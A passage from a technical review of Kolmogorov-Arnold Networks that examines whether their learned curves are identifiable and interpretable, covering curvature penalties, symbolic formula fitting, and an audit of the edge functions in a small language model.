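One might hope that more data would at least make the curves settle down as the predictions improve. For the predictions, Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove that the mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

(log n / n)^(2r/(2r+1)),

where n is the number of data points and r measures how smooth the true curves are. The proof covers the best-fitting network within set limits on its curves, when the true function has the same form. For r = 2, ten times as much data cuts the error about sixfold, ignoring the logarithm. In a simulation with one unit and five inputs, the error fell 38-fold as n grew from 400 to 25,600.

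The learned curves may not converge even when the predictions do. A network and its upside-down version fit equally well, so the best fit can alternate between ψ and −ψ as the data grow. Centring the curve and fixing its scale don't prevent this, because both versions satisfy those constraints. Someone comparing two trained networks should first match the signs, or identical units may look like opposites. As a small example, the two surviving hidden units in Liu and colleagues' test network differed only by a minus sign.

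In the simulations, some intervals of an outer curve's grid receive little or no data, and fitting can give the curve almost any height there. When Liu, Chatzi and Lai fitted their three test functions without limiting the heights, they found spline coefficients as large as 376, 972 and 7,680, where the limits would have been between about 6 and 10. Across 63 pairs of fits, the typical error was the same with and without the limit, though the errors of individual fits differed by up to a factor of five. Without the limit, a spike in a region with almost no data would dominate a plot of the whole grid.

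### Two layers or three

The number of layers can also decide whether the curves are readable. Liu and colleagues trained two KANs on

f = exp(½(sin π(x₁² + x₂²) + sin π(x₃² + x₄²))).

The formula has three steps, so a [4, 2, 1, 1] network can represent it with smooth curves. The first layer squares the inputs and adds them in pairs to get x₁² + x₂² and x₃² + x₄². The second layer applies the sines, and the third applies the exponential. The other network, with shape [4, 9, 1], has two layers and 45 curves, while the first has 11 curves. Its nine hidden units match the number in the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem for four inputs.

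Both networks learned from 3,000 random points with every input between −1 and 1. Training ran for 250 steps, with a finer grid after every 50. The three-layer network learned smooth curves, while some of the two-layer network's curves oscillated rapidly. A tutorial for the KAN software, *Example 2*, repeats the comparison and gives the errors (root mean square, on new data):

| Grid size | Three layers, 11 curves | Two layers, 45 curves |
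|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0046 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.0018 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.00015 | 0.0049 |
| 20 | 0.000010 | 0.0029 |
| 50 | 0.0000005 | 0.012 |

The function's values lie between 0.37 and 2.72, so an error of 0.0029 is small. Someone who checked only the predictions of the two-layer network at grid size 20 would probably be satisfied, and would then try to interpret oscillations that are not in the formula. The three-layer network is about as accurate at grid size 5.

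Liu and colleagues say that the two-layer network starts to overfit on fine grids. Overfitting can't fully explain the tutorial's run, because the training error also rose, from 0.0018 to 0.0076, between grid sizes 20 and 50. A finer grid can reproduce nearly everything a coarser one can, so the training procedure must have failed to find a good fit that was available.

The experiment therefore doesn't prove that a two-layer KAN can't represent the function with smooth curves. The tutorial says it can't, but the preprint by Liu and colleagues says only that the function "may not" have such a representation. Anatoli Vitushkin did prove in 1964 that some very smooth functions of several variables can't be built in this way from smooth functions of fewer variables.

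### Penalising curvature

A network with enough layers can use smooth curves, but training may still produce wiggly ones. Bagrow (2026), in *KANs need curvature*, explains that the usual KAN penalty doesn't prevent this because it depends only on the average size of each edge function. Over one full cycle of the slower wave, sin(x) and sin(10x) have the same average size, 0.64, so they receive the same penalty.

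Bagrow instead penalises curvature, the integral of the squared second derivative, ∫φ″(z)² dz. The penalty for sin(10x) is 10,000 times that for sin(x), and the penalty for a straight line is zero. *Free-Knots Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2025) had already proposed a penalty on second derivatives to stop splines from oscillating, and statisticians have penalised splines in this way for 30 years.

In practice, the penalty uses the numbers that define each edge function, the spline heights c and the weights w_s and w_b:

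penalty = Σ over edges [ Σ(second differences of w_s·c)² + 0.443·w_b² ].

A second difference compares a height with its two neighbours. Heights of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have second differences of 0 and 0, so they add nothing to the penalty. Heights of 0, 1, 0 and 1 have second differences of −2 and 2, and add 8. The last term covers the bend in the SiLU part. The penalty doesn't depend on the data, so it also smooths parts of the curve that no data point reaches.

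Bagrow tested the curvature penalty on sin(x + y²). With no penalty or the usual one, the networks fitted well but their curves were kinked and oscillating. With the curvature penalty, the curves resembled the true components: a straight line, a parabola and a sine. The next test used 14 physics formulas, with five random starts each. The table shows median errors and total curvatures for four of the formulas.

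| Formula | Error, no penalty | Error, curvature penalty | Curvature, no penalty | Curvature, curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−θ²/2σ²)/√(2πσ²) | 0.0015 | 0.0034 | 53 | 18 |
| q(E + Bv sin θ) | 0.075 | 0.056 | 112 | 37 |
| n₀/(exp(μB/kT) + exp(−μB/kT)) | 0.0016 | 0.0018 | 52 | 20 |
| nαεE/(1 − nα/3) | 0.0085 | 0.0084 | 766 | 627 |

The curvature penalty gave the smoothest networks for all 14 formulas. It also gave the lowest error for three of them and at most twice the lowest error for ten others. For the remaining formula, in the top row, its error was more than twice the lowest. The usual penalty sometimes greatly increased the total curvature, which reached about two million for the formula in the third row.

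Tripling a unit's inner curves multiplies their curvature by 9 and divides the outer curve's by 27, although the predictions and the shapes stay the same. So part of the improvement in the table could come from a change of scale. The plots for sin(x + y²) are better evidence because they show that the kinks are gone.

With very fine grids, the penalty can also improve accuracy. At a grid size of 200, one network without a penalty failed completely, with an error of about 0.5, while the penalised one reached about 0.001. Bagrow also tried weighting each edge's curvature by how strongly the edge affects the output. This more than halved the average error over ten random starts, from 0.026 to 0.012.

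Bagrow proves that a low penalty limits the curvature of the whole function, up to a constant that depends on the network and the data. The reverse isn't true, because a smooth function can be composed of sharply bending curves. For example, a warp followed by its inverse gives a straight line, however sharply each one bends.

### A simple description or the only one

The curvature penalty removes only some of the ambiguities. In the mixing example, the sin(20x₁) terms would disappear because they add curvature without improving the fit. But the penalty wouldn't restore the original curves, x₁² and 0. For x₁ between 0 and 1, a single parabola has a curvature of 4, while two half-sized parabolas, one in each unit, have a total of 2. So the curvature penalty spreads x₁² over both units, whereas the usual entropy penalty concentrates it in one. Straight lines have no curvature, so x₁ can still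 be split into 5x₁ and −4x₁. The penalty also doesn't fix the sign, because a curve and its mirror image bend equally.

Other definitions of simplicity produce other curves. Bagrow notes that a penalty on the absolute size of bends, like the one in the image-restoration networks, would favour straight pieces. If the predictions are the same, we can't tell from the data which version is right. Bagrow therefore calls smoothness "a modeling choice" and defends it because people can read smooth curves.

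Ordinary networks have this problem too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained them on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. It found that several different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part could have several interpretations that all passed the usual tests.

Even so, the curves describe exactly what a particular trained network computes. The two networks in the mixing example make the same predictions but respond differently to edits. Deleting the second unit doesn't change the output of the network with curves x₁² and 0, but in the network with the wiggles, it leaves x₁² + sin(20x₁) as the output. An engineer can correctly predict both results from the curves, so one who wants to prune or edit a particular network should read that network's own curves.

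A scientist who wants to learn how the inputs relate to the output needs conclusions that hold for every set of curves that makes the same predictions. For a single unit that meets Liu, Chatzi and Lai's conditions, shifting and rescaling don't change where an inner curve turns or whether one input's curve spans twice the height of another's. Whether an inner curve rises or falls isn't fixed, so the reader has to follow it through the outer curve to see which way the output moves.

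## Turning learned curves into formulas

Scientists who train a KAN often want an equation they can compare with theory and test on new data. Symbolic fitting aims to give them one by replacing each learned curve with a named formula that fits it closely. Liu and colleagues got their formulas for a knot's signature this way.

### From a curve to a formula

The usual procedure treats each edge separately:

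1. Run the data through the trained network and record the values that reach the edge, along with the edge function's output for each.
2. Take a library of simple functions g, such as x², sin x and eˣ. For each one, find the numbers a, b, c and d that bring a·g(bx + c) + d closest to the recorded points.
3. Choose the function that fits best.
4. Put it in place of the learned curve.
5. When every edge has a formula, train the network again briefly to adjust the constants.

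The usual measure of fit is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the curve. A perfect fit scores 1, and a flat line at the curve's average scores 0.

In step 2, ordinary linear regression gives the best a and d once b and c are fixed. Finding b and c is harder because they are inside g, and the search can get stuck. For example, if the curve is sin(10x) and the search starts at b = 1, small changes to b hardly improve the fit. The search may then settle on a nearly flat line, and the procedure rejects the sine even though it is exactly right.

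### Several formulas for one curve

A close fit doesn't identify a formula, because different functions can look the same over the visited range. Between −0.5 and 0.5, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by at most about 0.0003. The function √2·tanh(x/√2) also stays within 0.0008 of the sine there, so as a fit to the sine it has an R² above 0.999999. Further out, the three have little in common:

| x | sin x | x − x³/6 | √2·tanh(x/√2) |
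|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.247 |
| 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.480 |
| 1.5 | 0.997 | 0.938 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.14 | −1.5 | 1.37 |

The adjustable constants make the problem worse. Between −1 and 1, the wave 200 − 200·cos(0.1x) differs from x² by less than 0.001, and a slower, taller wave would come closer still. A cosine can therefore fit any parabola almost as well as the square does, and a little noise in the curve could determine which fits better.

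One response is to penalise complicated functions. In *KAN-SR*, Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025) multiply each function's mean squared error by 5 to the power of the function's complexity, then choose the function with the lowest score. If a straight line has complexity 1 and a sine has complexity 3, they choose the sine only if its error is less than 1/25 of the line's. They set the complexities by hand and tuned them during their experiments, so different complexities could produce a different formula from the same curve.

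### Choosing by the whole network's error

*In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) judges each function by the error of the whole network. It leaves out the complexity penalty because, when several functions nearly tie, the penalty can determine which one is chosen on grounds unrelated to the network's accuracy.

The formula that best fits a learned curve may not be the one that best preserves the network's output. Suppose formula A misses the curve by 0.05 everywhere, while formula B misses it by 0.1 on half the data and is exact on the rest. A fits better, with a mean squared error of 0.0025 against 0.005. But if the next curve is flat wherever B is wrong, using B leaves the network's output unchanged, while using A changes it.

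Their greedy method starts with the edge with the highest importance score. It puts one function from the library on that edge, trains the whole network for 100 steps, measures the error on held-out data, and restores the network. After trying every function, it keeps the one with the lowest error and moves to the next edge. Each function is therefore chosen with the earlier formulas already in place. With a library of 25 functions, this takes 2,500 training steps per edge, compared with 200 for a whole stage of ordinary training.

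Most of the selection in their gated method happens during training. Every edge starts as a mixture of all 25 functions, with weights that add up to 1. An entropy penalty favours mixtures with a few large weights, and pruning cuts each edge's list to ten functions and eventually to five. The method then keeps the function with the largest weight and checks this choice with a short greedy search over the five.

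Sovrano and colleagues tested these methods on ten physics formulas from the Feynman collection in SRBench, a standard set of symbolic regression tasks. Each network had one hidden layer, including two units that multiply. The researchers changed one setting at a time:

- the number of adding units, from 5 to 100
- the strength of the penalty on edges, from 0.0001 to 0.1
- the number of pruning rounds, from 1 to 5
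- the random seed, with three values.

The next table gives median test errors (mean squared) over the first three kinds of change. The middle column is for fitting each edge of a spline network separately. The last two columns use whichever whole-network method had the lowest median on that task.

| Task | Each edge alone | Whole-network choice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I.12.1 | 9.49 | 0.0212 | −99.8% |
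| I.9.18 | 0.0992 | 0.000248 | −99.8% |
| I.13.4 | 69.4 | 0.643 | −99.1% |
| I.10.7 | 0.0736 | 0.00134 | −98.2% |
| II.21.32 | 0.00113 | 0.0000325 | −97.1% |
| I.34.1 | 0.0188 | 0.00209 | −88.9% |
| I.12.4 | 0.000381 | 0.000141 | −63.0% |
| II.6.15b | 0.000222 | 0.000168 | −24% |
| II.6.15a | 0.00258 | 0.00237 | −8% |
| II.34.29a | 0.000217 | 0.000487 | +124% |

The abstract's figure of up to 99.8% comes from the top row. The median change in error over the ten tasks is about −93%, but on one task the error more than doubled. On the last three tasks, the best method was to fit each edge on its own in a network with smooth bumps instead of splines. So the form of the learned curves matters as well as the method for choosing formulas.

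The largest percentages also reflect how badly the usual procedure can fail. Task I.12.1 is the law of friction, F = μN. A network with multiplying units can represent this product using only straight lines, which the library contains, yet fitting each edge alone gave a median error of 9.49. On I.13.4, the usual procedure's error averaged 1,310 across three random seeds with otherwise identical settings, with a standard deviation of 2,210, while the greedy method's error averaged 0.74.

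The greedy method also gets much more training. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give the methods the same amount of compute, so some of the greedy method's advantage may come from the extra training steps. The gated method was less reliable. On two tasks, none of its runs succeeded at the standard settings, perhaps because pruning removed useful functions before the weights had settled.

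### How often is the formula right?

Sovrano and colleagues report that fitting each edge alone often gave different functions after small changes in the settings, but they don't count how often this happened or give the rate at which any method recovered the true formula. Their main measure is test error, which can be low even when the formula is wrong, as with the sine and the cubic.

Sovrano and colleagues explain that a recovery rate would need a rule for deciding when two formulas are the same. Their library contains both sine and cosine, and cos x is sin(x + π/2), so two runs that choose different names for one edge may still describe the same curve. Comparing whole formulas is even harder, since different sets of curves can give identical predictions. The researchers suggest that future work could measure how many functions two formulas share, or how many edits turn one into the other.

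### Building formulas in during training

Training an ordinary KAN does not favor curves that match a library. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, therefore include simple functions from the start. Each edge function is a sum of candidate terms: functions from a library, usually a few sine and cosine waves, and an ordinary spline. Every term has a gate, and training adjusts the probability that the gate is open. A term stays in the final network if that probability is above one half.

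Each open gate adds a penalty, weighted 1 for a simple term and 15 for a spline, roughly the number of coefficients each one needs. With 800 training points and the standard penalty, a simple term is worth keeping if it lowers the mean squared error by about 0.8%, while a spline has to lower it by about 12%. The spline remains available for curves that the library can't express.

Bagrow and Bongard's simplest test is sin(x)/x, for x between 1 and 15, in a network that multiplies two learned curves. An ordinary KAN predicted the values accurately, but no single library function matched either of its curves to within 1%. Any factor can move from one curve to the other without changing the product, so many other pairs of curves fit the data as well as sin x and 1/x do. The gated network found sin x and 1/x. With 1/x removed from the library, the gated network's spline still learned it almost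 exactly in three of five runs, whereas the ordinary KAN's splines never did.

Bagrow and Bongard measure symbolic fidelity, the share of active edges that a short formula can match. This doesn't measure how often the true formula is recovered, because real data have no known true formula and a matching formula may be wrong. The next table counts an edge as matched if a single function from a library of x, x² and sine fits it with an R² of at least 0.99, and it reports medians over 30 training runs.

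| Data | Prediction R², ordinary KAN | Prediction R², gated | Edges matched, ordinary KAN | Edges matched, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 0.911 | 0.912 | 14% | 33% |
| Strength of concrete | 0.915 | 0.894 | 26% | 82% |
| Power-plant output | 0.932 | 0.937 | 13% | 50% |
| Superconductor temperature | 0.696 | 0.682 | 3% | 25% |

The gated networks were much easier to put into formulas, with little or no loss of accuracy. But the comparison favours them somewhat, because the functions they could use in training overlap with the ones in the test.

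Bagrow and Bongard also compared the networks on ten known formulas from the Nguyen benchmark, using three network shapes and six definitions of a match. The gated networks had higher fidelity in 114 of the 180 comparisons and tied in the other 66. However, they were less accurate. Their typical error was at most 1% of the output's standard deviation in 23 of the 30 combinations of formula and shape, compared with 29 for ordinary KANs.

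Two of these results show that fidelity can be high even when the formula is not recovered. One formula is x³ + x² + x, for x between −1 and 1. The test library has no cubic, but two of its functions together matched the learned curve to within 1%. At least one of those functions must have been a sine, because x and x² cannot produce the cubic bend. The other formula is 2·sin(x)·cos(y). A network with no hidden layer is an additive model, and its best curves for this product are flat. All the gates closed, leaving the network with no active edges, so its fidelity is 100% by convention.

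*Symbolic-KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2026) goes further by removing the spline fallback. Despite the name, its networks are made of neurons instead of edge functions. Each neuron starts with several weighted sums and a mixture of library functions for each. Training gradually narrows these to one sum and one function, then fine-tunes the constants.

They also report results case by case, without a recovery rate. For x², trained on values from 0 to 5, the network kept a straight line followed by a square, and its predictions still followed the parabola outside that range. This is a clear success on an easy problem. For sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4·cos(5x), the network kept six units, including sines, a cosine and 1/(1 + x²). The error was under 1%, but the network recovered only pieces that resemble the formula.

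The choice of functions also depended on the input range. Faroughi and colleagues trained networks with 24 units on a differential equation whose exact solution is sin³(6x). Between −2 and 2, 13 of the units used a sine or cosine, and the first layer was mostly exponentials and squares. Between −4 and 4, 21 units used a sine or cosine. Faroughi and colleagues take this as a sign that the network finds the right structure as the range grows. But the functions chosen on the smaller range were a poor guide to the solution, even though the error there was only 0.06%.

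### A fit score for every edge

In *Neural Network Solvers for Nonlinear ODEs*, Patukuri, Rao and Mallikarjunaiah (2026) give readers much of what they need to judge such formulas. They trained small KANs to solve five differential equations and plotted the learned curves for one, a model of air flowing past a wedge. Each curve covers only the range of values its edge receives. The legend names the best-fitting of eight functions for each plotted edge and gives its R², so readers can see which labels to trust.

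On each of the five problems, between 65% and 95% of edges had an R² above 0.99, and the median R² was at least 0.998. Edges with low scores were nearly constant and contributed little to the output. R² divides the error by the curve's variance, so an almost flat curve can score badly even when the fit misses it by very little.

The match rates are far higher than the 3% to 26% for ordinary KANs in the previous table, but that doesn't show that these networks are more readable in general. Patukuri and colleagues had eight functions to choose from instead of three, and their networks learned smooth solutions instead of noisy measurements. A match rate is hard to interpret without knowing the function library and the data, including for larger networks such as the language model in the next section.

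High scores also don't mean the formulas could replace the curves. An R² of 0.998 leaves a typical error of about 4.5% of the curve's standard deviation, while the best KANs solved these equations with relative errors below 0.003%. Errors in a curve's slope can be even larger than errors in its height. When Patukuri and colleagues refitted trained splines on a finer grid in the usual way, the network's values barely changed. But for equations of second order or higher, which involve the slope of the slope, the training error rose by 8 to 31 orders of magnitude. They had to refine the grid in a way that preserved the curves exactly. Replacing the curves with fitted formulas would need a similar check.

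Even when each edge closely matches a library function, the combined formula may not be simple. One of the five solutions is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which equals ½ + ½·tanh(x/2). A single function from the library could represent it, but the spline network uses ten edges.

### Predictions outside the data

A formula gives a definite prediction outside the visited range, which a spline does not. Far beyond its grid, a KAN's edge function is only a scaled SiLU, whatever the data looked like. The sine and the cubic predict 0.14 and −1.5 at x = 3, so one measurement there would rule out at least one of them. The measurement needn't be that far out, because at x = 1.5 the two already differ by 0.06, 200 times their largest difference in the original range.

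Not every formula should be taken this literally. In one of Bagrow and Bongard's networks for concrete strength, the main contribution to strength combines a straight line in the logarithm of age with two waves. It rises at a slowing rate from day 3 to day 365, as the strength of real concrete does, but because of the waves it may not keep rising after that. Bagrow and Bongard warn against reading a cycle into the formula. It describes the first year well, but there is no reason to expect its predictions for later decades to hold.

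Physics offers a case where the extra prediction is the whole point. If light has speed 1, relativity combines two speeds u and v in the same direction into

(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v),

where artanh undoes tanh. The right-hand side is a KAN with three curves. Physicists call artanh u the rapidity, and Liu and colleagues suggest that someone who had never heard of it could discover it from a trained KAN.

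Whether the data could identify the correct formula would depend on the speeds it covers. The library that Sovrano and colleagues use also contains the tangent and its inverse, which give the rival formula arctan(tan u + tan v). For speeds up to 0.3 times the speed of light, this differs from the relativistic formula by less than 0.004, so slightly noisy data couldn't separate them. At u = v = 0.9, the relativistic formula gives 0.994 and the rival gives 1.19, which is faster than light, so an experiment with fast particles would show which is correct.

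## A small language model: an audit of 884,736 learned functions

A network with hundreds of thousands of edges has too many curves for a reader to examine, so a computer has to score them and the reader has to rely on the scores. In 2026, ACS-USP, a group at the University of São Paulo, reconstructed and scored all 884,736 edge functions in the feed-forward layers of a small language model. In *KAN for Language Models*, Alves describes the aim as finding out what those functions learn. The group also scored untrained networks and networks with finer grids, and these comparisons change the meaning of several of the main figures.

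### A model that talks like a fish

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. This model represents each token with 384 numbers, called channels. An ordinary feed-forward layer would pass them through 1,536 neurons with a fixed activation function and combine the results into 384 new numbers. The São Paulo group instead used a single KAN layer, with a curve from every input channel to every output channel. That makes 384 × 384 = 147,456 curves per layer, or 884,736 across six layers.

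Each curve is a SiLU plus a cubic spline with a grid size of 2. The spline has five bumps, so training sets six numbers per curve. Together the curves use 5.3 million of the model's 9.8 million parameters.

The training text is very narrow. It consists of 60,000 synthetic conversations from the *GuppyLM* project, covering 60 topics, in which a fish named Guppy talks in short sentences about water, food, light and life in a tank. Training counted only errors in the fish's replies. The model reached a loss of 0.288, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 75%.

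Alves explains that the group used a small model so that it could cover every curve. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 768 channels and would need four times as many curves per layer. Alves considers a full study at that size infeasible. But computing the scores should take only about four times as long per layer, so the main difficulty may be interpreting the results.

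### Most curves bend, even before training

The researchers calculated each curve from the model's stored weights, at 200 points across its grid, without running any text through the model. Early in training, the training procedure had moved each grid once to fit the values its channel was receiving. The grid is therefore a rough guide to the range of values the channel receives, though that range may have shifted later in training.

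They then measured how far each curve f is from a straight line:

nonlinearity score = ‖f − line‖ / ‖f‖.

Here "line" is the best-fitting straight line, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over the 200 points. A straight line scores 0, and x² between −1 and 1 scores 0.67. The group counted an edge as nonlinear if it scored above 0.1, and as inactive if its activity, the root-mean-square height of the curve, was at most 0.01.

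By these definitions, 87.8% of the edges were nonlinear and 0.4% were inactive. The nonlinear share depends heavily on the cutoff. In a repeat with three random starts, that share averaged 97% with a cutoff of 0.05 and 67% with 0.2.

A cutoff of 0.1 is easy to pass. Between −1 and 1, the SiLU alone scores about 0.23, so an edge that had learned nothing beyond a scaled SiLU would count as nonlinear. The group repeated the audit on BabyLM, a standard collection of about 10 million words chosen to resemble the language children encounter, and also scored an untrained network of the same design:

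| Measure | Fish text, trained | BabyLM, trained | BabyLM design, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median nonlinearity score | 0.281 | 0.294 | 0.272 |
| Nonlinear edges | 87.8% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Inactive edges | 0.40% | 0.44% | 0.52% |
| Most active curves that fit a simple formula | 93.3% | 92.8% | 64.3% |

The shares of nonlinear and inactive edges were almost the same before and after training, so they are very weak evidence of what the model learned. The close match between the fish text and BabyLM in these rows is also less informative than it looks, because an untrained network matches them too. Only the last row changes much with training. The agreement there is more informative, because BabyLM has a larger vocabulary and far more varied text.

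The nonlinearity score doesn't distinguish a KAN from an ordinary network either. The researchers took an ordinary model trained on the fish text, varied one input channel of its first feed-forward layer while holding the others at zero, and recorded one output channel. The resulting curves had a median score of 0.282. Unlike the KAN's edge functions, these curves don't add up to the layer's output, because each neuron applies its function to a mixture of all the channels.

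### Four templates for every curve

The group also used functional principal component analysis to look for common shapes. This method finds a few template curves that can be mixed in different amounts to reproduce a whole collection of curves as closely as possible. Four templates accounted for 99.9% of the variation among the curves in each layer.

An untrained network with the same grid also gave 99.9%, and varying the size of the random starting coefficients a hundredfold did not change the figure. The result is therefore not evidence that the model had found four basic operations and used them everywhere. Each curve has six adjustable numbers, so six templates can always reproduce everything. Four are nearly enough because the bumps overlap so much. If five such bumps have independent random heights, four templates capture about 99.97% of the variation.

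An earlier draft of the study gave 82.3% for the untrained network and described its curves as oscillating rapidly, which would have suggested that training simplified the curves. The researchers withdrew the figure because five bumps can't produce such oscillations, and concluded that it must have come from a network with a finer grid. The untrained network is a useful control only if it has exactly the same kind of curve as the trained one.

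Čadež, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, made a similar comparison in image classifiers. In KANs with polynomial edge functions, several trained curves kept the main shape they started with. After the researchers removed differences in height and sign, the curves in each layer had a common shape. A network with almost five times as many curves had no greater variety of shapes. Another type of KAN learned widely varying curves on the same images, so the lack of variety probably comes from the polynomial form rather than the images.

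### Formulas that fit only on a coarse grid

The São Paulo group next tried to match the most active curves with formulas from a library of six smooth functions, requiring an R² of at least 0.99. They report results for the "top 50" edges. This apparently means 50 per layer, or 300 in total, because the reported 18.7% matches 56 curves out of 300 but no whole number out of 50. If so, the match rates cover about one curve in 3,000.

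In trained networks, 93–97% of these curves matched a formula, compared with about 63% in untrained ones. So six smooth functions can fit many arbitrary curves on a grid this coarse. But the grid can't be the whole explanation, because the match rate is higher after training, so training makes the most active curves simpler. The formulas are only close approximations over the grid, and the researchers don't present them as laws the model discovered.

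They then trained the same model with finer grids:

| Grid size | Bumps per curve | Loss | Four templates, trained | Four templates, untrained | Formula matches, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.288 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 8 | 0.312 | 91% | 91% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 13 | 0.371 | 75% | 65% | 13.3% |

The share of curves that match a formula falls from 97% to 18.7% when the grid size rises to 5, so not every KAN trained on this text learns simple curves. Training makes the curves more intricate when the grid allows it, even though the predictions don't improve.

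The researchers rule out too little training as the cause because they consider the losses in the table comparable. This is convincing for grid size 5, where the loss is only 8% higher than for grid size 2, but less so for grid size 10, where it is 29% higher despite longer training. At grid size 20, the loss was still 3.02 after 16,000 steps, twice the usual number, so the 1% match rate comes from a network that had failed to train properly.

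The 63% match rate for untrained curves applies only to grid size 2, so we can't infer from it whether training still makes curves simpler on finer grids. At grid size 10, four templates explain 65% of the variation before training and 75% after, which hints at a small effect. A penalty on curvature, like Bagrow's, might also recover smoother curves on finer grids, but we would need to check whether those curves predict the text equally well.

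### Removing a quarter of the curves

The group also ranked all the edges by activity and found that deleting the least active 20–25% raised the loss by less than 0.005. Only 0.4% of the edges had counted as inactive, so most of the deleted curves were small compared with the others rather than flat.

An ordinary network can lose a similar share of its feed-forward neurons. This table gives the increase in loss on the fish text for each method, relative to the complete network:

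| Share removed | KAN edges, least active first | KAN edges at random | Ordinary neurons, least active first | Ordinary neurons at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 0.591 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| 50% | 0.073 | 1.591 | 0.088 | 0.236 |

In the KAN, removing random edges did far more damage than removing the least active ones. The activity score therefore identifies edges that can be removed with relatively little damage. It can be computed from the stored weights alone, whereas ranking ordinary neurons by activity requires running text through the network.

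But the ordinary network could also lose a quarter of a layer with about as little damage when its least active neurons were removed first. Up to 30%, removing neurons at random did no more damage than this. The network may have so many unneeded neurons because its feed-forward layers have 1,536 of them for 384 channels. It also started from a lower loss, and with 30% of its neurons removed, its loss was 0.283, almost the same as the complete KAN's 0.282 in this test.

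Ranking ordinary neurons by weight size worked much worse beyond 20%, raising the loss by 0.072 at 30% and by 0.538 at 40%. Comparing a KAN only with that method would have made the KAN look far better than it was.

### The price of a readable layer

The researchers also asked whether KAN layers could replace ordinary ones. On the fish text, the audited design did slightly worse than the ordinary network, with a loss of 0.288 against 0.277. It also took about twice as long to train and to generate replies. The ordinary network had more parameters, 11.6 million against 9.8 million, but their other comparisons suggest size alone doesn't explain the difference.

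*Reading Single Neurons Through Their Learned Activation Functions* trains four designs for BabyLM, each with about 13.8 million parameters, using ten random starts. The designs include SwiGLU, an ordinary layer in which some numbers control how much of the others passes through. The learned functions are built from polynomials in the Chebyshev design and from ratios of polynomials in the rational design. BLiMP tests grammar by checking which of two sentences a model rates as more likely, and EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world in a similar way. Guessing scores 50% on each test.

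| Feed-forward layer | Loss | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% | 50.2% |
| Chebyshev | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Rational | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| Ordinary | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% | 49.8% |

The differences in loss are small but very consistent across random starts, though they don't carry over to the language tests. The rational design scored 0.7 points higher than the ordinary one on BLiMP but lower on the supplement, and every model scored close to chance on EWoK.

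The group audited a different kind of learned function from those in this table. The rational design splits the channels into eight groups, uses one function for each group, and mixes the channels with ordinary weights. A reader therefore gets a handful of curves per layer, each applied to many channels. The design with a separate spline on every edge scored only about 59% on a smaller version of BLiMP, roughly four points below the designs in the table. The designs that performed about as well as ordinary layers lacked the separate function on each edge that had made the audit possible.

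A Chebyshev layer needs less than 1% more arithmetic than an ordinary one, but it ran 9.2 times slower on an Apple laptop chip and 5.5 times slower on an Nvidia graphics card. Standard software has no fast routine for the learned functions, so evaluating them took about 90% of the layer's time on the Apple chip. *InKAN* (2026) reports almost the same share, 91%, for a spline KAN layer. It rewrites the spline formula so that a computer can evaluate it in one step instead of several.

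### Larger models

The São Paulo group ran two larger comparisons, each only once. In a model with about 125 million parameters, they gave every edge a tiny neural network instead of a spline. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, was 20.96, compared with 16.58 for an ordinary model. At 286 million parameters, a rational design was about 5% worse at predicting text than a SwiGLU model, and it processed tokens at a little over half the speed. The rational model improved with more training, but the group didn't train the SwiGLU model for longer, so the gap might have remained.

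Barez and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in November 2026, writing that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated KANs at the scale of large language models. *A KAN-based Non-linear Factorization for Embedding Layer Compression* (2026) suggests that KANs are still rare in language processing because their training is unstable and the inputs lack the smoothness that suits splines.

Dhurandhar, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Expanding Gated Continued Fraction Architecture for Feedforward Layers in Language Models*, point out that KANs are often ten times slower to train than ordinary networks of the same size. They replace feed-forward layers with continued fractions instead:

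w₀·x + 1/(w₁·x + 1/(w₂·x + …)).

This design was tested in several established architectures, including GPT-2 and Llama-3, and made the models without separate expert layers about a third smaller. But each w·x mixes all the channels, and a unit's output depends on several of these mixtures at once, so no single curve shows what the unit does and the layer is no easier to read.

### Eight curves out of 83,968

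Auditing every edge avoids the problem of plotting only a few. In *DecompKAN*, Mysore (2026) trained KANs to forecast measurements such as weather and heart rate. The model splits each series into a slow trend and a faster remainder, with a separate KAN for each part. The first layer of each KAN has 83,968 edges, and the plots show only the eight with the largest span.

In these plots, the curves for the trend are mostly smooth, while those for the remainder are sharper. The weather model's curves tend to oscillate, and the heart-rate model's look more like thresholds. Mysore takes this as a sign that KANs adapt their functions to the data. But choosing curves by span favours tall and steep ones, and most edges in the first layer were close to zero. Plotting the eight largest curves of an untrained network would show how much of the variety comes from the selection.

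Mysore's accuracy tests also suggest that the curves added little to forecast accuracy. Replacing the KAN with linear layers raised the error by 2.5% on weather data and lowered it by 1.4% and 2.8% on two electrical transformer datasets.

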